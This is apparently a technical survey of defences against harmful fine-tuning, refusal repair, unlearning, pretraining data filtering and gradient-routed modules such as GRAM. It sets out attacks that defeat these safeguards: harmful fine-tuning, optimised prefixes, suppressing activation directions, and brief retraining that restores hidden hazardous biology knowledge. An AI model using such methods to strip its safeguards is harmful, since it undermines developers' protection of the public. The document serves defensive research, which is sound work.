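The table shows the average percentage of requests for malicious code that succeeded after harmful fine-tuning.

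| What the provider protects | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.1 |
| First-token probabilities | 71.9 |
| First-token probabilities and the first token of the refusal | 61.7 |
| The whole refusal | 43.3 |
| First-token probabilities and the whole refusal | 23.1 |

The full defence raised the probability of opening with a refusal to between 0.34 and 0.77, recovering 63% to 83% of what was lost in harmful training. In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, for example, harmful training reduced the probability from 0.86 to 0.05, but with the defence it was 0.59, a recovery of two-thirds of the loss. The defended models also refused fewer harmless requests and solved more programming tasks than the originals.

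SafeHold is sensitive to its settings, though. Halving the weight on the whole refusal raised average attack success from 23% to about 49%, and doubling it raised attack success to about 38%. A provider would have to find a good setting for its own model and couldn't assume that a stronger penalty is safer.

### Restoring refusals afterwards

A company that has already fine-tuned a model can try to put the refusals back without more training. Chhabra and colleagues' method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction r from the original model and edits some of the fine-tuned model's weight matrices. If such a matrix used to produce the output h, it now produces

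h + α(r · Πh)r

where α sets the strength. Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful requests. For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.1. If a harmful request gives Πh = (5, 5), then r · Πh = 7 and the output moves 0.7 units towards refusal. If a harmless one gives Πh = (1, 0), it moves only 0.06 units. The result resembles conditional steering, but it is built into the weights and needs no separate detector.

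The repair greatly reduced harmful answers in some models. Compliance with harmful requests in the model's own field fell from 71.8% to 7.0% for the Gemma finance model and from 28.8% to 11.6% for the Llama medical model. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The largest side effect was a 5-point drop on a reading-comprehension test for the Gemma finance model. The Llama finance model improved little. Its compliance with harmful financial requests fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%, and two of four kinds of attack worked as often as before. Chhabra and colleagues also had to tune the settings for each model.

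The original model's refusal direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. In a version of the method without Π, the original direction cut the success rate of an automated attack on the Llama medical model from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's own direction cut it only to 25%. Further measurements suggested that fine-tuning had weakened the refusal signal in layers before the one the researchers edited. SPECTRA therefore seems to compensate for the weakened signal without undoing the changes that weakened it.

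### Training refusals that last longer

Someone who downloads a model's weights can leave these repairs out. To protect against this, the developer would have to make the refusals more durable before releasing the weights.

Zhang and colleagues tried to do this by changing the safe replies used in the original safety training. They had chat models write replies that explained what was wrong with each harmful request and suggested something safer. They first had to weaken some of these models' refusals, because otherwise those models mostly produced stock phrases.

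They then trained three base models on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies and 9,000 harmless examples, followed by another 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully before and after the second round of training.

| Model | Safe replies used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 |
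| | Chat model's usual replies | 46.5 | 63.8 |
| | Request-specific replies | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 |
| | Chat model's usual replies | 18.3 | 73.2 |
| | Request-specific replies | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 |
| | Chat model's usual replies | 37.7 | 68.7 |
| | Request-specific replies | 35.1 | 60.6 |

Request-specific replies produced the safest model both before and after later training, but every model lost much of its safety. These replies did not always make safety more durable. In Qwen, the rate of harmful answers rose by 30 percentage points with request-specific replies and by 26 with fixed refusals, so the final advantage of request-specific replies came entirely from a safer start. The evidence for durability is better in Llama. In a separate test, further training on mathematics reduced Llama's refusals of harmful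 requests from 67.7% to 34.2% with request-specific replies, and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the remedy suggested by the first-words account, training the model to switch to a safe reply after starting an unsafe one. Models trained this way often lost less safety in later training, but mainly because they were less safe to begin with. After that later training, they gave more harmful answers than models without the remedy in eight of nine comparisons.

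A good safety score at release is weak evidence of how long the refusals will last. A version of Mistral trained with direct preference optimization gave harmful answers to about 0.1% of harmful requests. After further training on 10,000 harmless examples, it gave harmful answers to 75%. When the preference data was chosen to favour more natural safe replies, the figure was still 71%.

Longer explanations could also reveal something useful to an attacker. Under a strict standard for actionable detail, 5.2% of the Llama model's answers failed when it had learned from request-specific replies, compared with 4.0% when it had learned from fixed refusals. All the further training in these experiments was harmless, so they don't show whether the new refusals would survive someone deliberately training the model to comply. A model that never learned the skill should have the advantage in that case.

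## Removing a skill from a trained model

Pretraining a large model again without the dangerous material would be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a skill from a model that already has it. Their main approach, unlearning, trains the model further on two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, such as research on making viruses more dangerous, and the retain set covers what it should keep.

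### Two ways to unlearn

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each token, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. Raising the loss to 4.6 cuts the probability to 0.01.

Gradient ascent keeps changing the model even after it has lost the answer, because the loss has no upper limit and the push gets stronger as p, the probability the model gives that answer, falls. Jin, Ma and colleagues applied it to a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026). The model's score on hazardous biology questions fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, the level of guessing, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 82.4% to 28.1%, and it could no longer solve any school mathematics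 problems.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage:

L = −L_forget + αL_retain

The constant α sets how strongly the training protects other abilities. In the same Qwen model, this kept MMLU at 81.2%, but the biology score hardly changed, ending at 81.0%.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's activations instead of its predictions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It minimises

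L = ‖φ(x_forget) − cu‖² + α‖φ(x_retain) − φ₀(x_retain)‖²

Here φ is the activation at a chosen layer, φ₀ is the original model's activation there, u is a fixed random direction, and c is a large number. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous text with activation (2, 3) then has a forget loss of 4² + 5² = 41. Training drives the activations for all hazardous texts towards (6, 8), which leaves later layers with little to distinguish one question from another. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text where they were.

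### The usual test

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote them about knowledge close to the most dangerous material, but not the material itself, so that the test wouldn't help an attacker. To check that these questions were a good proxy, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 private biology questions that were more sensitive. Before unlearning, and again after it, each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones.

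Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Unlearning should bring a model's score close to that without lowering its scores on general tests such as MMLU. RMU does well by this standard. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues found that RMU cut Zephyr 7B's score on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, but its MMLU score only from 58.1% to 57.1%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, published in November 2026, still uses these two scores to compare a new method with RMU.

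A steady average score can hide damage to related subjects. An early version of Li and colleagues' method largely preserved scores on college biology and computer science but greatly lowered scores on virology and computer security. A company that wants its model to repair software would notice the loss in computer security.

### Why a low score doesn't prove removal

WMDP measures which answers a model chooses, and a model can choose wrong answers while its weights still encode the right ones. RMU's objective doesn't require erasing knowledge, because the model can meet it by learning to recognise hazardous text and fill its own activations with noise. Jin and colleagues' version of RMU changed weights only in layers 7 to 9 of the 40-layer Qwen model.

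Li and colleagues tried to rule this out with the early version of their method. Linear readouts trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded on the original Yi 34B within 50 steps but still produced gibberish on the unlearned version after 2,500. But noise in the activations could cause both checks to miss knowledge that the weights still held. A readout uses only activations, and Łucki and colleagues warn that the standard search also works poorly when activations are noisy.

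They therefore adapted their attacks to unlearning. They compared RMU with negative preference optimization (NPO), a method related to gradient ascent whose updates become smaller once the model has moved far enough from the original. They also used direct preference optimization to train a third copy of Zephyr to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics. The table shows each model's percentage score on the biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%.

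| Attempt to recover the knowledge | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Optimised text placed before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Suppressing a direction at each layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Training on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Training on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

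The retain set contained none of the hazardous material, so the ten examples in the last row can't have taught the model the answers. Suppressing directions changes no weights, yet it restored the RMU model's original score.

Arditi and Chughtai had earlier suppressed a single direction and recovered much of the knowledge, but not all of it (*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, 2024). They concluded that RMU has a shallow part, the noise, and a deeper part that keeps some knowledge inaccessible after the noise is gone. Łucki and colleagues recovered the rest by using a different direction at each layer, so the deeper part probably also hid knowledge rather than removing it.

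### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Retraining on hazardous examples is harder to interpret, because the model might learn the answers again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that nobody can infer from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Their measure was

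recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

If the two accuracies are 70% and 75%, the recovery rate is 93%. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods tested, including gradient difference and RMU. Even when RMU was made so strong that accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to preserve dropped to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

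The result was different for random birthdays that the researchers had added to the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or after training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so these methods may have truly removed most of the birthdays. Experiments that use invented facts can therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

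The method suits facts better than skills. Deeb and Roger note that it would be hard to divide coding into independent parts, since practice on some programs helps with others. Exploit writing would be hard to divide for the same reason.

### More recent tests

Later methods have done somewhat better, but retraining still reverses most of them. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied each of 11 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and then retrained the model. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a variant of it. Six methods appeared to resist retraining, with accuracy rising by about 1 point or less. Three of these had hardly changed the model, so there was little accuracy to regain. The other three had damaged it so badly that it could no longer answer general questions either.

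Two other papers used invented biographies, which should be an easier case. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method and a strong competing method both became less effective after one pass of retraining on the forget set. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a new method resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO, but less well than a model retrained without the data.

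Some researchers make resistance to retraining part of the objective. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that NPO leaves a model at a point where small changes to the weights can undo the unlearning. A developer can instead train the model to keep its low score under the worst small change to its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) evaluates another approach with Deeb and Roger's retraining test. Among models with nearly equal scores after unlearning, those trained with its method recovered less.

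### A criterion for removal

How fast a model relearns a skill has to be compared with a baseline, because a model that never had the skill can learn it too. The natural baseline is a model of the same design that never saw the relevant data. The skill has been removed if relearning it takes about as much training as the baseline model needs to learn it.

By this criterion, fine-tuning did not remove the original skill from some of Jain and colleagues' counting models. These models regained it with 2% to 22% of the training needed by a model that had never had it.

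A skill can meet the criterion for removal even if someone could eventually restore it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that with enough data and computing power, even models pretrained without the dangerous material should partly acquire the skill. The comparison also has to use the attacker's best training settings, and the unlearned model has to remain generally capable, because otherwise ruining the model would count as removing the skill.

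### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model would meet this criterion if it behaved just like one that had never learned the skill. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The same happened when they removed multiplication and division from models while keeping addition and subtraction.

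A randomly initialised network trained on the same outputs behaved just as well, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This method, called distillation, trains a new network to imitate another. The new network starts without the skill and learns almost nothing about it from the outputs it imitates.

A real developer has no English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning and then distilled the result into a fresh network. This made relearning much slower with all three unlearning methods they tried, and in some cases almost as slow as for a model trained on filtered data. The results depended on the unlearning method. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the permitted operations and 6.8% on the forbidden ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that pushes the model towards random answers.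 The network distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning.

Distilling into a fresh network costs a lot of computing, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β scales the noise. With θ = 0.5, α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.3, the new weight is 0.2 + 0.018 = 0.218. A higher α makes the skill harder to regain but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing.

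These models were small, and Korean is much easier to separate from English than exploit writing is from software repair. On WMDP, UNDO made Gemma 2 2B more resistant to relearning, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

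### Moving knowledge into removable experts

In mixture-of-experts models, hazardous knowledge is normally spread across the experts and the parts they share. REX, a method from Jin and colleagues, tries to gather that knowledge in new experts that the developer can delete.

REX first adds eight experts to each layer by copying existing ones that the router uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. It selects those with the largest difference in use, so it would copy an expert chosen for 12% of hazardous tokens and 3% of general ones before one chosen for 30% and 28%. It also scales down the weights of the experts it copied.

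The model then trains on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts. These are switched off for general text, which updates only the original experts. Two more loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and general tokens elsewhere. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

The table compares REX with RMU alone on the Qwen model. It shows scores in percent before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions without life-science material.

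| Version of the model | Biology, before | MMLU, before | Biology, after | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 82.4 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts attached | 32.4 | 77.2 | 42.8 | 78.7 |
| REX, fine-tuned after deleting them | 32.4 | 77.2 | 63.0 | 79.4 |

REX lowered the biology score more than RMU did, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 5 points, while RMU did not lower it. Across the three models Jin and colleagues tested, most of the drop in MMLU was in biology and health subjects. With the new experts restored, the Qwen model scored 80.8% on the hazardous questions, so a developer could keep that version for approved users.

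Jin and colleagues emphasise the result in the third row, but only the developer can produce it. The developer reattaches the new experts, fine-tunes the whole model and deletes those experts again, which removes much of what the model relearned about biology. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the relevant result for them is in the last row, where the score rises by more than 30 points after harmless training.

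That final score of 63.0% is almost the same as the 62.9% the model scored after deletion but before the round of RMU. Harmless training seems to have undone the RMU step and left only the effect of deleting the experts, which had removed about a third of the model's original margin over guessing. The two scores were just as close in a second model, Intern-S2, but in Gemma 4 more of the RMU step's effect survived. The effect of deletion depended on which experts were removed. In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%.

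On cybersecurity questions, the REX and RMU versions of the Qwen model scored almost the same before fine-tuning, at 28.2% and 27.5%. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the released REX model scored 35.9% and the RMU model 40.6%, so REX's advantage was smaller here. An attacker would train on hazardous text instead, which would probably restore more of the knowledge.

### A constraint under another name

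Most unlearning methods for finished models constrain behaviour. RMU closely fits the toy model of refusal, except that the system outputs noise instead of a refusal when the harm score is high. The skill s stays in place. Łucki and colleagues' attacks work as they would against refusals. Text placed before the question keeps the model from recognising the hazard, and suppressing directions in its activations keeps it from responding to the hazard with noise. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning and safety training share the same weaknesses.

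Unlearning does differ from refusal training in some ways. When Łucki and colleagues decoded answers directly from the activations at each layer, they reached 48.2% accuracy on the refusal-trained model and 31.8% on the RMU model. NPO also withstood most attacks better than the other two methods, which they think may be because it removes some knowledge. But it lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points. Retraining on 1,000 examples from the retain set fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models.

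Distillation into a fresh network comes much closer to removal, at least in small models, and REX seems to remove part of the knowledge and hide the rest. For the other methods, a provider that takes the name "unlearning" literally could relax other safeguards by mistake. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning partly to protect models that customers can fine-tune through a service. But fine-tuning on ten harmless examples restored most of what RMU had hidden, and a provider that screened customers' data for dangerous content would have no reason to reject those examples.

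## Keeping a skill out, or in a detachable part, during pretraining

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the skill. A developer pretraining a new model can instead filter the dangerous material out of the training data, or train on it but confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that can be switched off later.

### Filtering documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering as a way to keep out the kind of biological knowledge that WMDP tests for. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

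Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier then selects which of the others to remove. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model did.

For most of the training, though, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of documents. This also removed harmless biology, but it reduced the risk of missing something harmful. In one version, they used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents for a final stage of training on selected text.

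The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues modified WMDP, because a model could score 46% on the standard version by always choosing the longest answer, when guessing at random would score 25%. In their hardest version, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored no better than chance.

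The researchers then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Retraining on Wikipedia text, which restored much of the hidden knowledge in models protected by circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered ones. (Circuit breaking trains adapters to scramble a model's activations on harmful text.)

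The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they cover only a safer substitute for the most dangerous material.

Filtering also didn't stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts. When the relevant abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

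This matters for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That reply works well for a single fact but less well for a project that requires combining many papers, where the model's help with reading and planning may be more useful than any one fact.

### Filtering individual tokens

A long, otherwise harmless document may contain one dangerous paragraph, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the model still read these tokens but wasn't trained to predict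 them, and in the other, a placeholder replaced them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To measure how much a filtered model had failed to learn, they estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Matching the largest model trained with placeholders would take about 1/7,000 of the computing used for the full training, and matching the largest trained with document filtering would take about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

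The model trained with placeholders scored near chance on two medical exams. It lost a little ability in biology, but the researchers detected no loss in other subjects.

The skill is easier to restore than the factor of 7,000 implies, because an attacker would train directly on medical text, which is much more efficient than general pretraining. When Rathi and Radford did this, the largest model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered model. The largest model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much.

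That is a much smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found. The cause isn't clear because the studies differ in subject, model size and test. One possible cause is that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed documents against false alarms. Even a small amount of missed text may make relearning easier.

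Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtering makes a model harder to control, since a model may need to know something about a subject to recognise which requests to refuse. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions.

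The other filtered models didn't share this advantage. The one that had read medical tokens without learning to predict them refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. The one trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford suggest that placeholders make refusal easier to learn because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In support of this, readouts from the filtered models separated medical from non-medical text well but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole filtered subject, but might struggle to make it refuse only its most dangerous part.

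### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic's own experiment had a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell by a third. The researchers found no significant loss on their tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose.

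The unfiltered model had learned little about these subjects, so the experiment can't show how well the filter would work on a model that had learned much more. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy on test documents can be misleading. Of the six kinds of classifier they tried, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that the synthetic test documents were too different from real training text.

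### Routing what a model learns

A filtered model lacks the skill for every user, including a virologist working on a vaccine. To serve the virologist too, the developer would have to train a second model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed training on all the data but controlling which weights learn from each part of it.

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes. In its simplest form, a weight w changes according to

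w ← w − η × m × g

where g is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and m is 1 if this weight may learn from this example and 0 if it may not. Suppose η = 0.1 and a virology paper produces a gradient of 3 for a weight in the virology part and 2 for a weight elsewhere. With m = 1 for the virology weight and m = 0 for the other, the virology weight falls by 0.3 and the other stays the same. Both weights still help to predict the text, so the virology part can build on the model's general knowledge without having to learn English again.

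When gradient routing confines what a model learns about one topic to a chosen part of the network, what it learns about related topics can end up there too, without being routed. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They trained a language model so that, over a range of layers, learning to predict the word "California" could affect only one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, that coordinate was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Absorption could give gradient routing an advantage over filtering. A dangerous document that a filter misses trains the whole model, but with gradient routing, some of what the model learns from a missed document might still end up in the part that can be removed.

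The original method blocked gradients at the activations, which also disturbed learning in other parts of the network. One of the researchers wrote in an online discussion of *Gradient Routing* that this method hurt performance "a lot" in a small model trained on children's stories. Masking the gradients of individual weights, as in the formula above, worked better.

### Coping with mislabelled data

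Labels are a serious problem for any filter. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of the target documents only by flagging so many others that 56% of its detections were wrong. Their own method, SGTM (selective gradient masking), lets a developer leave uncertain documents unlabelled. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject and trains the model by these rules:

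| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole model | Reserved part |
| Labelled as safe | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | Whole model |

The rule for safe text teaches the model to work without the reserved part. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

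Shilov and colleagues first trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill. In one test, they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

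With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any Spanish text that the filter misses. With a reserved part, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In gradient measurements, unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved part, which fits the idea of absorption. These models performed somewhat worse in English than models trained with filtering.

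They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. SGTM removed more of it than a strict filter that also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model needed about 5% to 6% more compute than a normally trained model to reach the same general performance.

To test whether the knowledge was gone, the researchers retrained several models until they predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did. This took 50 steps for a model treated with RMU, 325 for one trained without the biology articles, and 350 each for the SGTM and strict-filter models. Those 350 steps included 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds as many as in the original training data.

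SGTM thus comes close to the relearning standard for removal, at least in a small model. Some of the resistance to relearning may come from the SGTM-trained model being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with an equally weak model trained without the biology articles, the two recovered at about the same rate in the later stages of relearning.

### GRAM

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, extends this approach to several subjects. The researchers, most of them at the company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic. They wanted a single training run to replace several filtered ones, so that a developer could give different users different skills.

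Each layer keeps a full-sized MLP block, called the core, and gains a small extra MLP for each dual-use subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever ones are switched on:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core, which is always on, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if not. Suppose the core outputs (2, 1), the virology module outputs (0.5, −0.3), and the cybersecurity module outputs (−0.2, 0.4). With only the virology module on, the layer's output is (2.5, 0.7). With both modules off, it is (2, 1).

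Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router. During training, the label on the text determines which modules run, and afterwards the developer decides.

In the main experiment, training followed two rules:

- On general text, the core and the other shared weights learn. For one batch in five, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core works well whether modules are on or off.
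- On dual-use text, the core runs together with the module for that subject. The module always learns, but the shared weights learn from only about half of these batches.

The shared weights are frozen only about half the time while the model learns from dual-use text, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes them simply as frozen. Updating them more often makes the model better but separates the subjects less cleanly.

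### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues compare models by how well they predict text on each subject. Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because an improvement that is easy early in training may take a great deal of computing later. They therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training steps an ordinary model needs to reach this loss) / (training steps the ordinary model received in total)

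For example, suppose an ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 2.6 after 12,000 steps and 2.5 at the end. If GRAM has a loss of 2.6 with the virology module off, its compute ratio is 12,000/20,000 = 0.6. It predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training, but this doesn't mean it has 60% of the skill.

Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects the developer keeps and 0 for those it removes, but 0 is unrealistic because general knowledge of English helps predict any English text.

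The ratio also shows that a cleaner separation can make the model worse on the topics it keeps. In a small experiment, Roland and colleagues varied how often the shared weights learned from text on the separated topics. When the shared weights never learned from that text, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for kept ones. When they always did, the ratios were 0.89 and 1.04.

### GRAM compared with the alternatives

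Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three other approaches:

- Filtering trains a separate model for each combination of subjects.
- LoRA branches start with a model trained only on general text, freeze it, and train one adapter for each dual-use subject. Here the adapter contains the skill, and not the constraint as in a safety adapter.
- MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

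The table shows average compute ratios for a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics standing in for dual-use subjects. The last column shows the ratio for removed topics after brief retraining on them.

| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
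| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering in every column. LoRA branches had the lowest ratios for removed topics, but that may partly reflect their weaker performance on all text. Retraining almost completely undid MaxEnt's removal.

The researchers then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM and LoRA branches gave results close to those of filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. With its virology module on, GRAM had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. Filtering used five times as much computing because it needed a separate training run for each of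 the five combinations they tested.

GRAM's performance on a subject stayed the same when other modules were on, whereas the LoRA adapters interfered with one another. One training run with four GRAM modules can therefore give 16 useful combinations, even though training never switched on all four together in this experiment.

GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. In a test with 400 million parameters, half the training text had no label. Filtering and LoRA branches treated that text as general, while GRAM switched on every module and trained the whole model on it. The average compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with each of the other methods. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. Roland and colleagues also had to make GRAM's modules much smaller to get good results, and they haven't confirmed that absorption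 is the cause.

### Larger models and retraining

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the only dual-use subject. As models grew, the compute ratio for removed subjects fell with filtering, GRAM and LoRA branches, while general performance held up. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with every subject, while larger ones learn more subject-specific material, so a larger model that never sees that material falls further behind.

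The result for the largest GRAM model calls for caution. The model performed unexpectedly well on virology, which the researchers attribute to a change in training. At smaller sizes, they had trained GRAM on the dual-use text three or four times as often to compensate for a weakness in how it combined updates. They fixed the weakness for the largest model but kept the extra repetition. They also trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

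After removal, the researchers retrained each model on about half a million tokens per removed subject, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted the retraining about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning in the 800-million-parameter test. But the researchers used little text compared with O'Brien and colleagues, whose attack used about 600 times as much.

The test also gets easier to pass as models grow, because it uses half a million tokens at every size. That was 1.3% of the text on each subject for the 800-million-parameter model, but a much smaller share for the 5-billion-parameter one. This explains some of the greater resistance at larger sizes.

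### One model for different users

A provider could use GRAM to give approved virologists a model with the virology module on and everyone else the same model with it off. The skill would be intact for the virologists and largely absent for other users. A jailbreak can get past a refusal because the model still has the skill, but no prompt can turn on a GRAM module, because the provider's software controls it. The provider can also turn a module partly on, which gives a user some of the skill without affecting general performance.

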